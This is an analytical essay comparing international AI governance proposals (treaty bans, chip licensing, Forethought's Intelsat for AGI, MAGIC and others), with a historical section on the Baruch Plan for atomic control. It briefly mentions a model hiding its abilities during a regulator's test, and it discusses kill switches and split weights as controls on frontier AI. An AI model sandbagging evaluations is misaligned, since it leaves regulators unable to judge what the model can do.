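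The United States and China seem unlikely to accept this, because other countries could outvote them both on the limit for their own AI companies. The later draft solves that problem by giving the two countries nearly all the power. A compromise might let members tighten the rules only with the consent of both countries and a majority of the other members.

*If Anyone Builds It* is otherwise at least as intrusive as its successor. It restricts research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning, and allows the agency to monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. Its rules on leaving the treaty and attacking violators are nearly the same as its successor's. Spreading power among more states would make the body more accountable, but it didn't narrow the reserved matters.

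### Certification and chip licences

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement called jurisdictional certification. Each state would write and enforce its own AI rules, and an International AI Organisation would certify the states whose rules met a common standard. Members would restrict trade with non-members to encourage them to join. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the organisation to the international bodies that deal with civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. The organisation would mainly check governments, whereas the IAEA inspects individual facilities.

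A certification treaty leaves states much freedom in how they meet the standard, but whoever writes the standard sets the limits of international control. A majority of members could add rules on privacy or political speech as conditions of certification, and a country that depended on trade with members would find it hard to refuse. A certification treaty would therefore need a closed list of subjects just as much as a ban would.

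Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments. National regulators would come first, requiring developers to report their largest training runs and assess the risks, and might eventually require permission to train or release a model. The agency would develop common safeguards, check that countries followed them and help share the benefits of AI. It could start with remote checks and later inspect the largest data centres.

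The usual threshold in this plan is 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 1,600 times the compute Estonia's model would need. Governments would raise it over time so that it applied to only a few companies. That would keep the agency's work narrow, but older models that might still be dangerous would no longer be covered.

The agency's broad purpose might also cause trouble. Belfield gives it the IAEA's double mandate, so it would have to both prevent unsafe development and increase AI's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity". If a court read its implied powers as broadly as the majority read the UN's in the 1949 *Reparation* opinion, the agency could claim a role in almost any public service that used AI. States could avoid this by having a separate body promote AI, or by stating that the agency's aims give it no additional powers.

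A Secure Chips Agreement would pressure states to follow the agency's safeguards. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that did. These make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so the restriction is far narrower than MIRI's control over sales to outsiders. Because chips soon become outdated, a country that lost access would gradually fall behind, but it could regain access by complying.

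Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, fears of espionage and Chinese objections to chip export controls. The plan might then make AI safer among the allies without restraining China, the other leading developer. Belfield also accepts that critics may see the chip agreement as unfair in the same way as the NPT, which allows only some countries to have nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, might particularly resent it.

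Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty that would impose a pause only if governments' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, decided it was necessary. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the pause would begin if the institutes found that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable.

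States would keep more freedom at first, but the most important decision, whether to pause, would still have to be made. If any one institute could trigger the pause, a single government could halt AI everywhere, while if all of them had to agree, the least cautious government could block it. A majority rule seems better, provided the institutes were independent enough to report findings their governments would not welcome.

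### When states police themselves

A treaty depends more on national regulators when foreign inspectors do less. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that each member should ban superintelligence at home under a "trust but verify" system. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter non-members. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, also has a longer treaty proposal, *A Narrow Path*.

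Critics of *A Narrow Path* have described how it could fail in China. In their scenario, the government signs the treaty and its regulators follow the rules at first. Then officials and companies that find the rules inconvenient press for small concessions. A regulator under-reports a training run, or accepts a test in which the model has hidden some of its abilities. Eventually a laboratory is close to building superintelligence, and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping to hide it.

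This scenario is plausible, and not only in China, because any government might go easy on a company it considered vital to its economy or army. The MIRI draft addresses this problem by using both American and Chinese inspectors, so neither country has to trust the other's regulators. A treaty with less intrusive inspection would need another way to solve it, perhaps by letting inspectors from several countries check a random sample of each regulator's work.

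*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules for developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. If so, licensing could work technically. But a national regulator could also hire independent auditors, so this doesn't settle whether the final authority should be national or international. The Chinese scenario is a reason to make at least some of the auditors answer to other countries.

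### How much each design leaves to states

The table compares the two full treaty texts with the two main licensing designs.

| Question | MIRI draft | If Anyone Builds It | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is reserved? | Training above 10²² FLOP, large chip clusters, some research | Much the same, with broader limits on research | Safeguards for the largest training runs, exports of top chips | The standard that national rules must meet |
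| What do states keep? | Existing models, small training runs, most applied research | Much the same | Licensing, enforcement and all smaller models | Writing and enforcing their own rules |
| Who can move the line? | The United States and China together | A Council majority for technical limits; any state can block an amendment | Governments and the agency, through shared safeguards | Whoever writes the standard |
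| What may inspectors do? | Check chips continuously, approve mid-sized runs, interview researchers | Much the same, through an international agency | Monitor remotely, later audit the largest data centres | Check governments' rules and enforcement |
| What does leaving cost? | All large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment | The same | Access to new advanced chips | Certification, and trade that depends on it |
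| What happens to outsiders? | Chip controls, sanctions, possible attack | The same | No large imports of advanced chips | Trade restrictions |

Trager and colleagues' design leaves states the most control, as long as the standard stays short. Belfield's comes next, though it might burden most countries even less, because they have no company able to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Under either design, Estonia could probably build its language model without asking the United States or China for permission. The two bans leave states much less control, and the later one leaves the least to states outside the Council.

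But the licensing designs allow frontier development to continue, so they accept a risk that the bans are meant to remove. Certified regulators will not satisfy someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. It is more useful for that person to compare the MIRI draft with a narrower ban.

Several of the draft's harshest provisions don't seem necessary for a ban. Members could keep the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but require reasons for any refusal below it, give other states a vote on amendments, and let a country that leaves keep its supercomputers if they remain under inspection. They could also exempt ordinary chips from the trade restrictions. The limits on research would be much harder to remove, because without them a fixed compute limit might stop working within a few years. States that want a lasting ban would probably have to accept some collective control over science.

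## Plans for a joint international AI project

In a joint project, governments build frontier AI together and give up developing it separately. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call this an international monopoly. They argue that it would need less invasive monitoring than a treaty that lets states keep developing AI within agreed limits, but might erode national sovereignty.

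Under agreed limits, many states and companies keep large clusters of chips, and inspectors have to find out what each cluster is computing. If a joint project has a monopoly, inspectors mostly have to check that nobody else is running a very large training job.

The project's lead also gives inspectors more time to catch cheating. If a treaty caps all training at 10²⁵ FLOP and one state secretly uses ten times as much, that state may have the most capable AI in the world, so inspectors have to catch it early. If a joint project is already training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a state that cheats by the same amount is still well behind. The lead makes cheating less rewarding, but it could also let the project dominate its own members.

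A monopoly reduces monitoring most when the alternative is a licensing regime, which has to judge many developers' systems one by one. It reduces monitoring less when the alternative is a flat ban like the one in MIRI's draft, because inspectors would have to look for much the same hidden clusters in either case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a reason to doubt that major powers would accept limits on AI, and therefore to consider a monopoly. But the researchers concluded that it was too soon to tell which arrangement would be most feasible.

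### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan is "Intelsat for AGI", which appears with a plain-English draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought offered it as work in progress and expected many of the specifics to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the organisation. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of AI chips. Taiwan is too, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join. Forethought presumes that the United States would reject China as a founder, so China could instead buy in as an ordinary member. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible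 alternative to one country deciding everything.

Members would promise not to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the organisation's approval. They would also have to let the organisation verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. The limit is a thousand times MIRI's and about twice what xAI used to train Grok 4, so at first it would restrict only a handful of companies. Estonia's hypothetical language model would use less than a ten-thousandth of that much compute.

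A research note summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for even narrower restrictions, with an international project limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to do AI research, and promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. This would leave states and companies more freedom, but inspectors would have to examine what each large model could do, which would reduce the monopoly's savings on monitoring.

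The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out. Forethought wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can slow down or pause at dangerous moments, but accepts that the plan would speed up AI development first.

The United States might be able to build AGI alone, so its partners need something to bargain with. They could share the cost and give the project first claim on advanced chips. They could also threaten to withhold supplies, including the chip-making machines that only the Dutch company ASML can provide. Forethought thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because its plan would require so little of the United States. Its core idea is to give other countries real influence over a fairly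 small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. The plan sets much tighter limits on what the allies may decide than on what the project may do.

### How the votes add up

Each country's votes would depend on its share of the project's equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that have respected the training limit and have not attacked members. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

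Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two thirds, so if every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders together hold 15, which would be just enough if they all agreed.

The plan doesn't say whether shares without votes still count towards the total. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and the count left those shares out. The United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds mark alone. In general, if x is the percentage of equity that carries no votes, the American share is

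52 / (100 − x)

which reaches two thirds when x is 22.

The 10% for countries in good standing may carry no votes either, because the treaty text lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If so, companies would need to buy only 12% of the equity for the United States to reach two thirds of the votes.

| Equity left out of the count | US share of votes | Two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
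| None | 52.0% | No |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
| The 23% for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 77.6% | Yes |

The third row could also apply to the project's first day, because the organisation would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably have no votes.

As another safeguard, Forethought would also require two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the United States would need five allies, and any four founders could block a decision. Once the United States has two thirds of the votes, this rule is the only check left. But the governance section of the appended treaty text omits it and requires only two thirds of the votes. If governments signed that text as it stands, the United States might be able to amend the treaty, release a model's weights or strip a country of its good standing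 without any ally's consent.

The rule on training has a similar gap. The treaty text says that the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold might change as algorithms improve, and that this is "up to Intelsat for AGI". Changing the threshold isn't among the nine kinds of major decision the treaty lists, so a simple majority would be enough. This means one member, the United States, could apparently move the boundary between reserved matters and internal affairs. Approving a training run above the threshold isn't on the list either, so the United States could lower the limit for everyone and then grant exceptions to its own companies.

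These are interpretations of a short draft, and Forethought clearly meant to give the allies a real check on the most important decisions. An ally could also argue that the threshold is part of the treaty, so changing it would be an amendment and require a two-thirds vote. But the text expressly allows the organisation to change the threshold, and the United States would have the votes to insist on its own reading.

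The original Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, had a stronger voting rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in 1964. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the US votes plus another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least some European countries had to agree. On a few matters, such as budgets and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock.

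This rule required a fixed amount of support from other members, so the United States could never satisfy it alone, however large its share became. An AI treaty could copy the rule and also treat changes to the compute threshold as major decisions.

Neither change would do much for countries outside the founding group. Half of the 10% of equity set aside for countries in good standing would be split equally and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, Kenya would get roughly 0.07% of the equity. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment.

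### Holding the United States to the bargain

The United States could ignore the voting rules and try to take over the project once it has AGI, so Forethought adds two physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that two thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.

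Cryptographers have known how to share a secret in this way since 1979. Here the secret would be the key that decrypts the weights. In the simplest version, any two countries can recover the secret together. The secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country holds a different point on the line. A country with only one point learns nothing about the number, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere, but two countries can combine their points to find the line. To require six countries, the project would replace the line with a polynomial curve of degree five, which takes six points to determine.

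Encryption protects stored copies of the weights better than copies in use, because chips need the decrypted weights whenever the model runs. Half the chips would be in the United States. A government that seized the data centres there might be able to copy the weights, unless the chips kept them inside sealed hardware that nobody could open. It could also press the American companies that had built the model to train another.

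Whether the kill switches help depends on how many founders must agree to use them, which the plan doesn't specify. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 5% chance each year of wanting to shut the project down for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. If any founder can act alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown in a given year is 37%. If three must act together, it is under 1%.

If the United States actually broke the agreement and each of the other eight founders had an even chance of daring to respond, at least one would respond more than 99% of the time, and at least three would about 86% of the time. These numbers are invented, and allies under American pressure would not decide independently. Still, requiring about three founders looks better than letting one act alone or requiring a majority.

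The draft treaty divides the data centres between the United States and the other founders, but it omits the kill switches, the split weights and the founders' vote. The main protections against an American takeover therefore appear only in Forethought's commentary, not in the text that governments would sign.

The founding terms would be temporary, and members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Forethought sets a high bar for AGI, which must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The founding terms could therefore outlast the members' ability to enforce new ones. The draft includes no fallback if the talks fail.

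Fairer terms replaced Intelsat's temporary ones in 1973, when the definitive agreements took effect. They capped the United States at 40% of the votes and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. But in the 1960s all sides expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence that it expected to lose. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI is growing.

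The allies have more leverage than they did over satellites, because the United States needs foreign technology to make AI chips but needed none to build satellites. That leverage is greatest before the project has its chips, so allies who want a fair settlement would do better to write its main terms into the founding treaty than to rely on negotiating them after AGI.

### The promise to respect sovereignty

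Besides receiving a few shares, countries in good standing could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in products made with AI and claim a fair share of newly valuable resources. They would also receive a commitment that nobody in the project would use AI, or capabilities derived from it, "to violate any country's national sovereignty". The same clause includes a promise not to use AI to persecute people on a country's own soil.

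This clause directly tries to protect internal affairs, but the protection is conditional. Countries that are not in good standing "do not receive these benefits", and the plain wording includes the promise itself among those benefits. The project's members decide who is in good standing, so a country could lose its protection in a vote in which it had almost no say. On Pettit's account, it would be dominated even if that vote never took place.

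Members could make the promise unconditional and punish violations by restricting trade. They may be reluctant to, because they might want to use AI-enabled sabotage against a state that was secretly building superintelligence. In that case, the treaty should state when they may use such sabotage, since an exception for any state out of favour would cover far more than secret superintelligence projects.

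The draft also doesn't define a violation of sovereignty or create a court to decide when one has occurred. An AI-assisted coup would presumably count, but cutting a country off from AI presumably would not, because the plan's main penalty is exclusion from AI-related trade. Yet a country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on the project's models might suffer more from losing access than from many acts that international law forbids.

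The project would also limit its AI's model specification, which Forethought sensibly proposes as a way to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But a model specification also covers what an AI may say, and in 2023 OpenAI wanted to leave that to individual countries. If the project had the only frontier AI, its members could decide what it may say to everyone who used it. They could instead set only the rules that prevent catastrophe or a seizure of power, and let each country choose the rest.

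### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a stricter monopoly, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban everyone else from training models above a compute threshold. The paper suggested starting at 10²⁴ FLOP and lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would remain unrestricted.

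The consortium's main aim would be safety. It would start by reproducing the abilities of existing models in designs it could prove safe, and would stop if it couldn't find such a proof. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as successors to the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and general-purpose systems would come later.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the ban would need no new monitoring within countries at first, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. This supports the idea that a monopoly can be less intrusive. But they expect members eventually to need a directory of chips and controls on chip-making equipment. As the compute limit fell, the ban would also cover more national projects each year. A large narrow model could exceed the limit too, so their exemption for narrow systems would help only if the treaty exempted systems based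 on their purpose.

The proposal contains no voting rule, so it leaves open who would lower the threshold, who would decide that a design was safe and who could dismiss the consortium's leaders. These are probably the most important questions for states deciding whether to join. Hausenloy and colleagues set out only to describe one possible future, without working out its politics or legislation.

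Secrecy would make it harder for members to control the consortium. The consortium would keep its systems off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and monitor their lives outside work. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, but few people would have access to the most advanced research. The consortium would also vet its findings before sharing them with researchers from member states, because findings about safer designs could also help someone build more powerful dangerous systems. These precautions are reasonable, but member governments can't easily tell whether the consortium is staying within its mandate if they aren't allowed to know what it has built. Each member would need at least a few inspectors of its own with full access.

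### Pooling to protect sovereignty

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) presents pooling as a way to keep sovereignty, whereas so far it has looked like a loss of sovereignty that states accept for safety. The paper is written for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources that are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

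They argue that such countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If the countries adopt American or Chinese AI, its suppliers could take their data, impose their own values or cut off the service. If they refuse it, their economies and armed forces will fall behind. Free downloadable models help for now, but the countries that make them may stop releasing the best ones for security reasons. Separate national companies would duplicate one another's costs and probably still lag behind.

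The bridge powers might reach the frontier by pooling their computers, researchers and data, and share control of the result. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware and electricity for the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. A group of rich countries could afford that, though it would also have to pay for chips, staff and many smaller experiments.

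A joint project without the United States would start with far less computing power than the Americans have. Its proponents cite data for October 2025 in which the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the American total. They hope to make up some of the difference with five planned European sites of more than 100,000 chips each, and with better algorithms. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes people who left for American laboratories and may not want to return.

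The case for pooling rests on the distinction between legal authority and practical independence. A country with no frontier AI keeps full legal authority over its hospitals, but it may have little choice about the AI they use. Joining a partnership would give it less freedom to act alone but more influence over technology it needs. This weakens the objection that any joint project must erode sovereignty, at least for countries that could never have built frontier AI themselves. A joint project would be a much clearer loss of sovereignty for the United States, which can build frontier AI alone.

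The partnership would still depend on chips designed by American companies, and its smaller members would depend on its larger ones. Abecassis and colleagues expect that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology from anyone. That is plausible, but they leave the voting rules to the founders, so a small country can't yet tell how much protection it would get.

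The blueprint also contains no ban on separate development. Members would therefore hand over little authority, but the plan would not by itself stop anyone from building dangerous AI. It might also add a third competitor to the race between the United States and China. Its supporters hope that the partnership would set a good example and give its members more influence in negotiations. A partnership with its own frontier AI would be harder to ignore in treaty talks, but it might also have more to lose from a treaty.

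Governments could also gain influence without creating an international body. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting people and governments around the world buy voting shares in the companies that build AGI. In one version, a single country could own up to 20% of the leading company. The company's home government would regulate it and promise not to nationalise it, while other countries would regulate its products within their own borders.

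Bostrom thinks this is more practical than an Intelsat for AI, particularly if AGI is near, because property law already exists and powerful investors would want to defend it. He also argues it would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership. On a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and a national project at about 0.96. Both are extremely unequal, and an international project might be more equal than either.

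States would hand over very little under this model, but foreign shareholders would depend on the host government to respect their rights. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries so that those countries could seize them if the host broke its promises. Like other forms of escrow, this would deter the host less as the host grew more powerful.

### An off switch for the members

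A proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" gives more weight to the danger of a runaway project than the other plans do. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power in a few secure sites and supervise all advanced AI research there. Member states would hold separate powers to shut the sites down. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could together trigger remote off switches. In an extreme case, a state with the means could bomb the data centres, which the organisation would deliberately build far from cities.

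The organisation's executive would borrow from the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries under a common authority in the 1950s. It would be strong enough to take decisions quickly, without waiting for every government to agree. National governments could check it, and a parliament could dismiss it. Member states could also vote to pause AI development against the executive's wishes, and a large minority of votes would be enough.

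Letting a 30% minority shut down the project gives members more protection against the collective body than Forethought's draft treaty does, because a group of states could stop the project even if the United States or the organisation itself wanted it to continue. It also avoids letting a single angry government shut the project down. But if many countries relied on the project's AI for public services, the minority could threaten to switch it off to win an unrelated dispute. The organisation could reduce that risk by letting a minority halt new training but requiring a majority to shut down models already in use.

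The plan's greatest weakness is how much it would place under collective control. The organisation would monitor everything its AI systems did in the outside world, and states could run them only for approved uses. A ministry that wanted AI to help draft a tax law or plan a police operation would need foreign approval, which it wouldn't need under a treaty that covered only training. The research monopoly would also grow, because the compute threshold would fall as algorithms improved. States would later regain control of more of their computing power, but the organisation would still monitor how they used it.

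The plan also involves pressuring states that don't want to join. France, Britain and other willing countries would warn that they might act against anyone who developed very advanced AI outside a cooperative framework. They would start with measures such as trade restrictions and could eventually launch missile strikes. The aim is to persuade the United States and China that cooperation is safer than a race. But a government that joined to avoid a missile strike would not have freely conferred powers on the organisation, and it would have a strong reason to leave once it felt strong enough.

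## The attempt to put only atomic energy under international control, 1945–1958

In 1946 the United States offered to hand the dangerous parts of its atomic industry to an international authority if other countries did the same. Governments would have kept control of everything else, including the harmless parts of atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it was offering, at least on paper, to give up that monopoly. The offer is probably the closest precedent for bounded sovereignty over a new and dangerous technology.

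Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about later technologies. They warn that it is only one case, and that a single large shock might have changed the outcome. People's reasoning during the episode is therefore better evidence than the outcome itself. They also had much less historical work on the Soviet Union than on the United States, so any account of Soviet motives is partly guesswork.

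### The line between safe and dangerous work

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee on atomic energy, led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the public administrator David Lilienthal. It turned to a group of consultants, the most influential of whom was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In March they finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own and run all dangerous atomic activities in the world. Countries and companies could carry on safe activities, some of them under licence.

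The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining uranium, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the materials that explode), and building the weapon. Mining uranium therefore counted as dangerous, as did enriching it, making plutonium and studying atomic explosives. An activity was safe if, even with very little supervision, it physically could not contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intended. The clearest example was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research. Small research reactors also counted as safe.

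*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Authority own the dangerous plants because its consultants didn't think inspection alone could work. A reactor that makes plutonium for power stations looks much like one that makes it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner meant to do. The report gives the example of uranium mining. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever the uranium is for. The consultants also thought that good scientists wouldn't want to work for a mere police force, and that it would fall behind the science and fail to recognise new dangers.

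*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* tries to limit what the Authority would control. It says that a complete monopoly "would be hard to live under" and that the Authority should take over only what security requires. It looks for ways to limit the Authority's control even at the dangerous plants. Making plutonium releases heat, which can generate electricity. The report suggests that the Authority could hand over the electricity as it left the plant, so that each country could decide how to distribute and use it.

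But the Authority would choose on strategic grounds which countries got these plants. The consultants wanted to spread the plants out so that a country that seized those on its soil would gain no lead, because its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. They expected that after a seizure, a country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

The line between safe and dangerous activities was least reliable for power reactors. The consultants counted some large ones as safe because they would run on "denatured" fuel, which contains an added material that makes it useless for bombs until somebody removes it. They thought that a country diverting such fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing was not technically possible, though people believed in it at the time. Their claim is broadly right for plutonium but too sweeping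 for uranium, which producers still dilute with a heavier isotope to keep it out of bombs.

The mistake affected how much of the industry the Authority would need to own. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor needed about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel. About half of a large atomic power industry would therefore belong to the Authority, and the rest would be open to countries and companies. Once scientists understood that plutonium could not be made safe in this way, any plutonium-fuelled reactors in the open half would have had to be transferred to the Authority. It could have ended up with far more than half of the industry without a vote to expand its powers.

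The consultants expected the line to move, though not for this reason. They wrote that "it will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to keep re-examining it would deserve no confidence. They wanted a charter to define the clear cases at each end. For the doubtful cases in the middle, they listed three possible judges: national governments, a UN organ such as the Security Council, and the Authority itself. They didn't choose among them, so the most detailed plan of the period left the power to set the boundary for later negotiation.

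### What Baruch changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American offer on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the division between dangerous and safe activities but let the Authority manage dangerous plants without owning them. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch wanted to leave more room for private companies, especially in mining.

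Baruch's main addition was punishment, with the treaty fixing penalties for five offences, from having a bomb illegally to interfering with the Authority's work. He also raised the possibility of punishing individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. He wanted no permanent member of the Security Council to be able to veto its own punishment, but said he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem". He wanted this limit on the veto because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time to act.

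Delegates applauded the speech, but according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other countries could threaten war whether or not the Security Council had voted. A vote might still have given them legal cover, but that looks like a small gain from an issue Baruch made central to the negotiations.

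In the speech, Baruch also said he wanted the Authority alone to study atomic explosives, arguing that only the best-informed agency could determine where the line between dangerous and safe activities lay. He therefore came closer than the consultants to letting the Authority set its own boundary. He also hoped that control would spread to other weapons, saying that a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. Countries giving up a winning weapon, he said, would need guarantees against biological weapons and gas, and perhaps against war itself. Any government that feared the controls would expand now knew that the plan's sponsor wanted them to.

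Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative. Countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect.

| Question | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | The Authority | The Authority, as owner or manager | Each country |
| Who decides what is dangerous? | The charter in clear cases, otherwise left open | Largely the Authority | Nobody, because the draft bans weapons and not activities |
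| Who punishes violators? | Left open | The UN, with no veto | National courts, and the Security Council with a veto |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | In stages, once the Authority exists | After a system of control is working | Within three months |

The last row describes a commitment problem. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, which would have revealed military secrets before the United States gave up much. The Americans could then have abandoned the process and kept their bombs, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet draft put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

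### Gromyko's reply

In December 1946 ten of the Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members voted for a plan based on Baruch's. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as an effective veto. Gromyko gave the fullest Soviet objection on 5 March 1947, in his *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council* (1947).

Gromyko argued that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947), a press report of the speech, shows that his main concern was the economy. He said the Soviet Union could not hand "the fate of its national economy" to a body whose majority might take one-sided decisions, and whose goodwill it could not count on. He objected to giving inspectors unlimited access to equipment and operations, and accused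 the United States of seeking a monopoly on atomic energy.

By June 1948 this last charge had become more specific. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko described the proposed Authority as a sort of international trust under American control, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would do as they liked.

Gromyko made both of the usual complaints about bounded sovereignty, that the limit on the body's powers was meaningless and that the body would dominate its members. He had a point about the first. Baruch promised as little interference as possible with countries' economic plans, but the Authority would also have licensed the safe activities and leased out their fuel. If atomic power had become as important as people then expected, an agency that controlled the fuel would have had a say in where countries could build industry.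 Atomic energy produced almost no electricity in the 1950s, so the interference would have been slight for years, but nobody could have known that in 1947.

The complaint about domination was stronger. The United States could usually rely on a large majority in the UN, and the Soviet Union had just seen from the vote of ten to none, with two abstentions, how a control body might divide. On Pettit's account, a body that could always outvote the Soviet Union would dominate it. But Gromyko's remedy, keeping the veto, would have protected only great powers such as the Soviet Union and the United States. Countries without a veto, such as Poland or Brazil, could still have been punished.

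### The answers in the UN debates

Warren Austin, the American delegate, answered Gromyko on 10 March 1947. According to *U.S. Refutes Soviet on Atomic Issue and Carries U.N.O*, he "hotly denied" that the United States wanted a monopoly and recalled that it had taken the lead in proposing international control. He added that the Soviet plan would provoke an atomic arms race. His reply concerned American intentions, but Gromyko had also objected to the balance of votes, which sincere intentions would not have changed.

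John Hickerson, another American, gave a better answer in the United Nations' *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949). He argued that if countries kept explosive atomic materials, no inspection system could be stronger than their good faith. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, had said that his country was using atomic explosives to blow up mountains. Hickerson replied that the same explosives could destroy cities at any time. A treaty could not leave peaceful explosives to each country and place only military ones under collective control, because they were the same thing. For that reason, he considered a plan without effective control worse than no plan.

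He also wanted continuous inspection beyond declared sites, which would have been hard for any government, and especially for the Soviet one. Hickerson remarked that Vyshinsky had seemed to boast about how inaccurate maps of the Soviet Union were, while American petrol stations gave maps away.

When opponents said that a ban by itself would not stop a country from secretly making bombs, Gromyko answered that one could say this of any treaty. That is true, but countries tolerate occasional breaches of most treaties because a breach seldom threatens their survival.

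Some supporters of the majority plan conceded part of the objection. According to a United Nations summary of a committee debate, one delegate accepted that the control body would have far-reaching powers and would reduce countries' sovereignty. The delegate said this made it all the more important to include safeguards and to define the body's relationship with states and the rest of the UN. Most speakers on both sides instead questioned each other's motives.

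The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about the order in which the steps toward control should happen. In the autumn of 1949 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, complained that control would start with uranium mines all over the world, while American plants making nuclear fuel would stay free of it indefinitely. According to United Nations records of the talks, the American delegate, Hickerson, challenged him to find this in the plan, though Malik had already quoted a passage that called raw materials "the logical starting point" of any system of control. A few weeks later Hickerson told the General Assembly that the two countries would remove the fuel from their weapons at exactly the same moment, but he gave no date.

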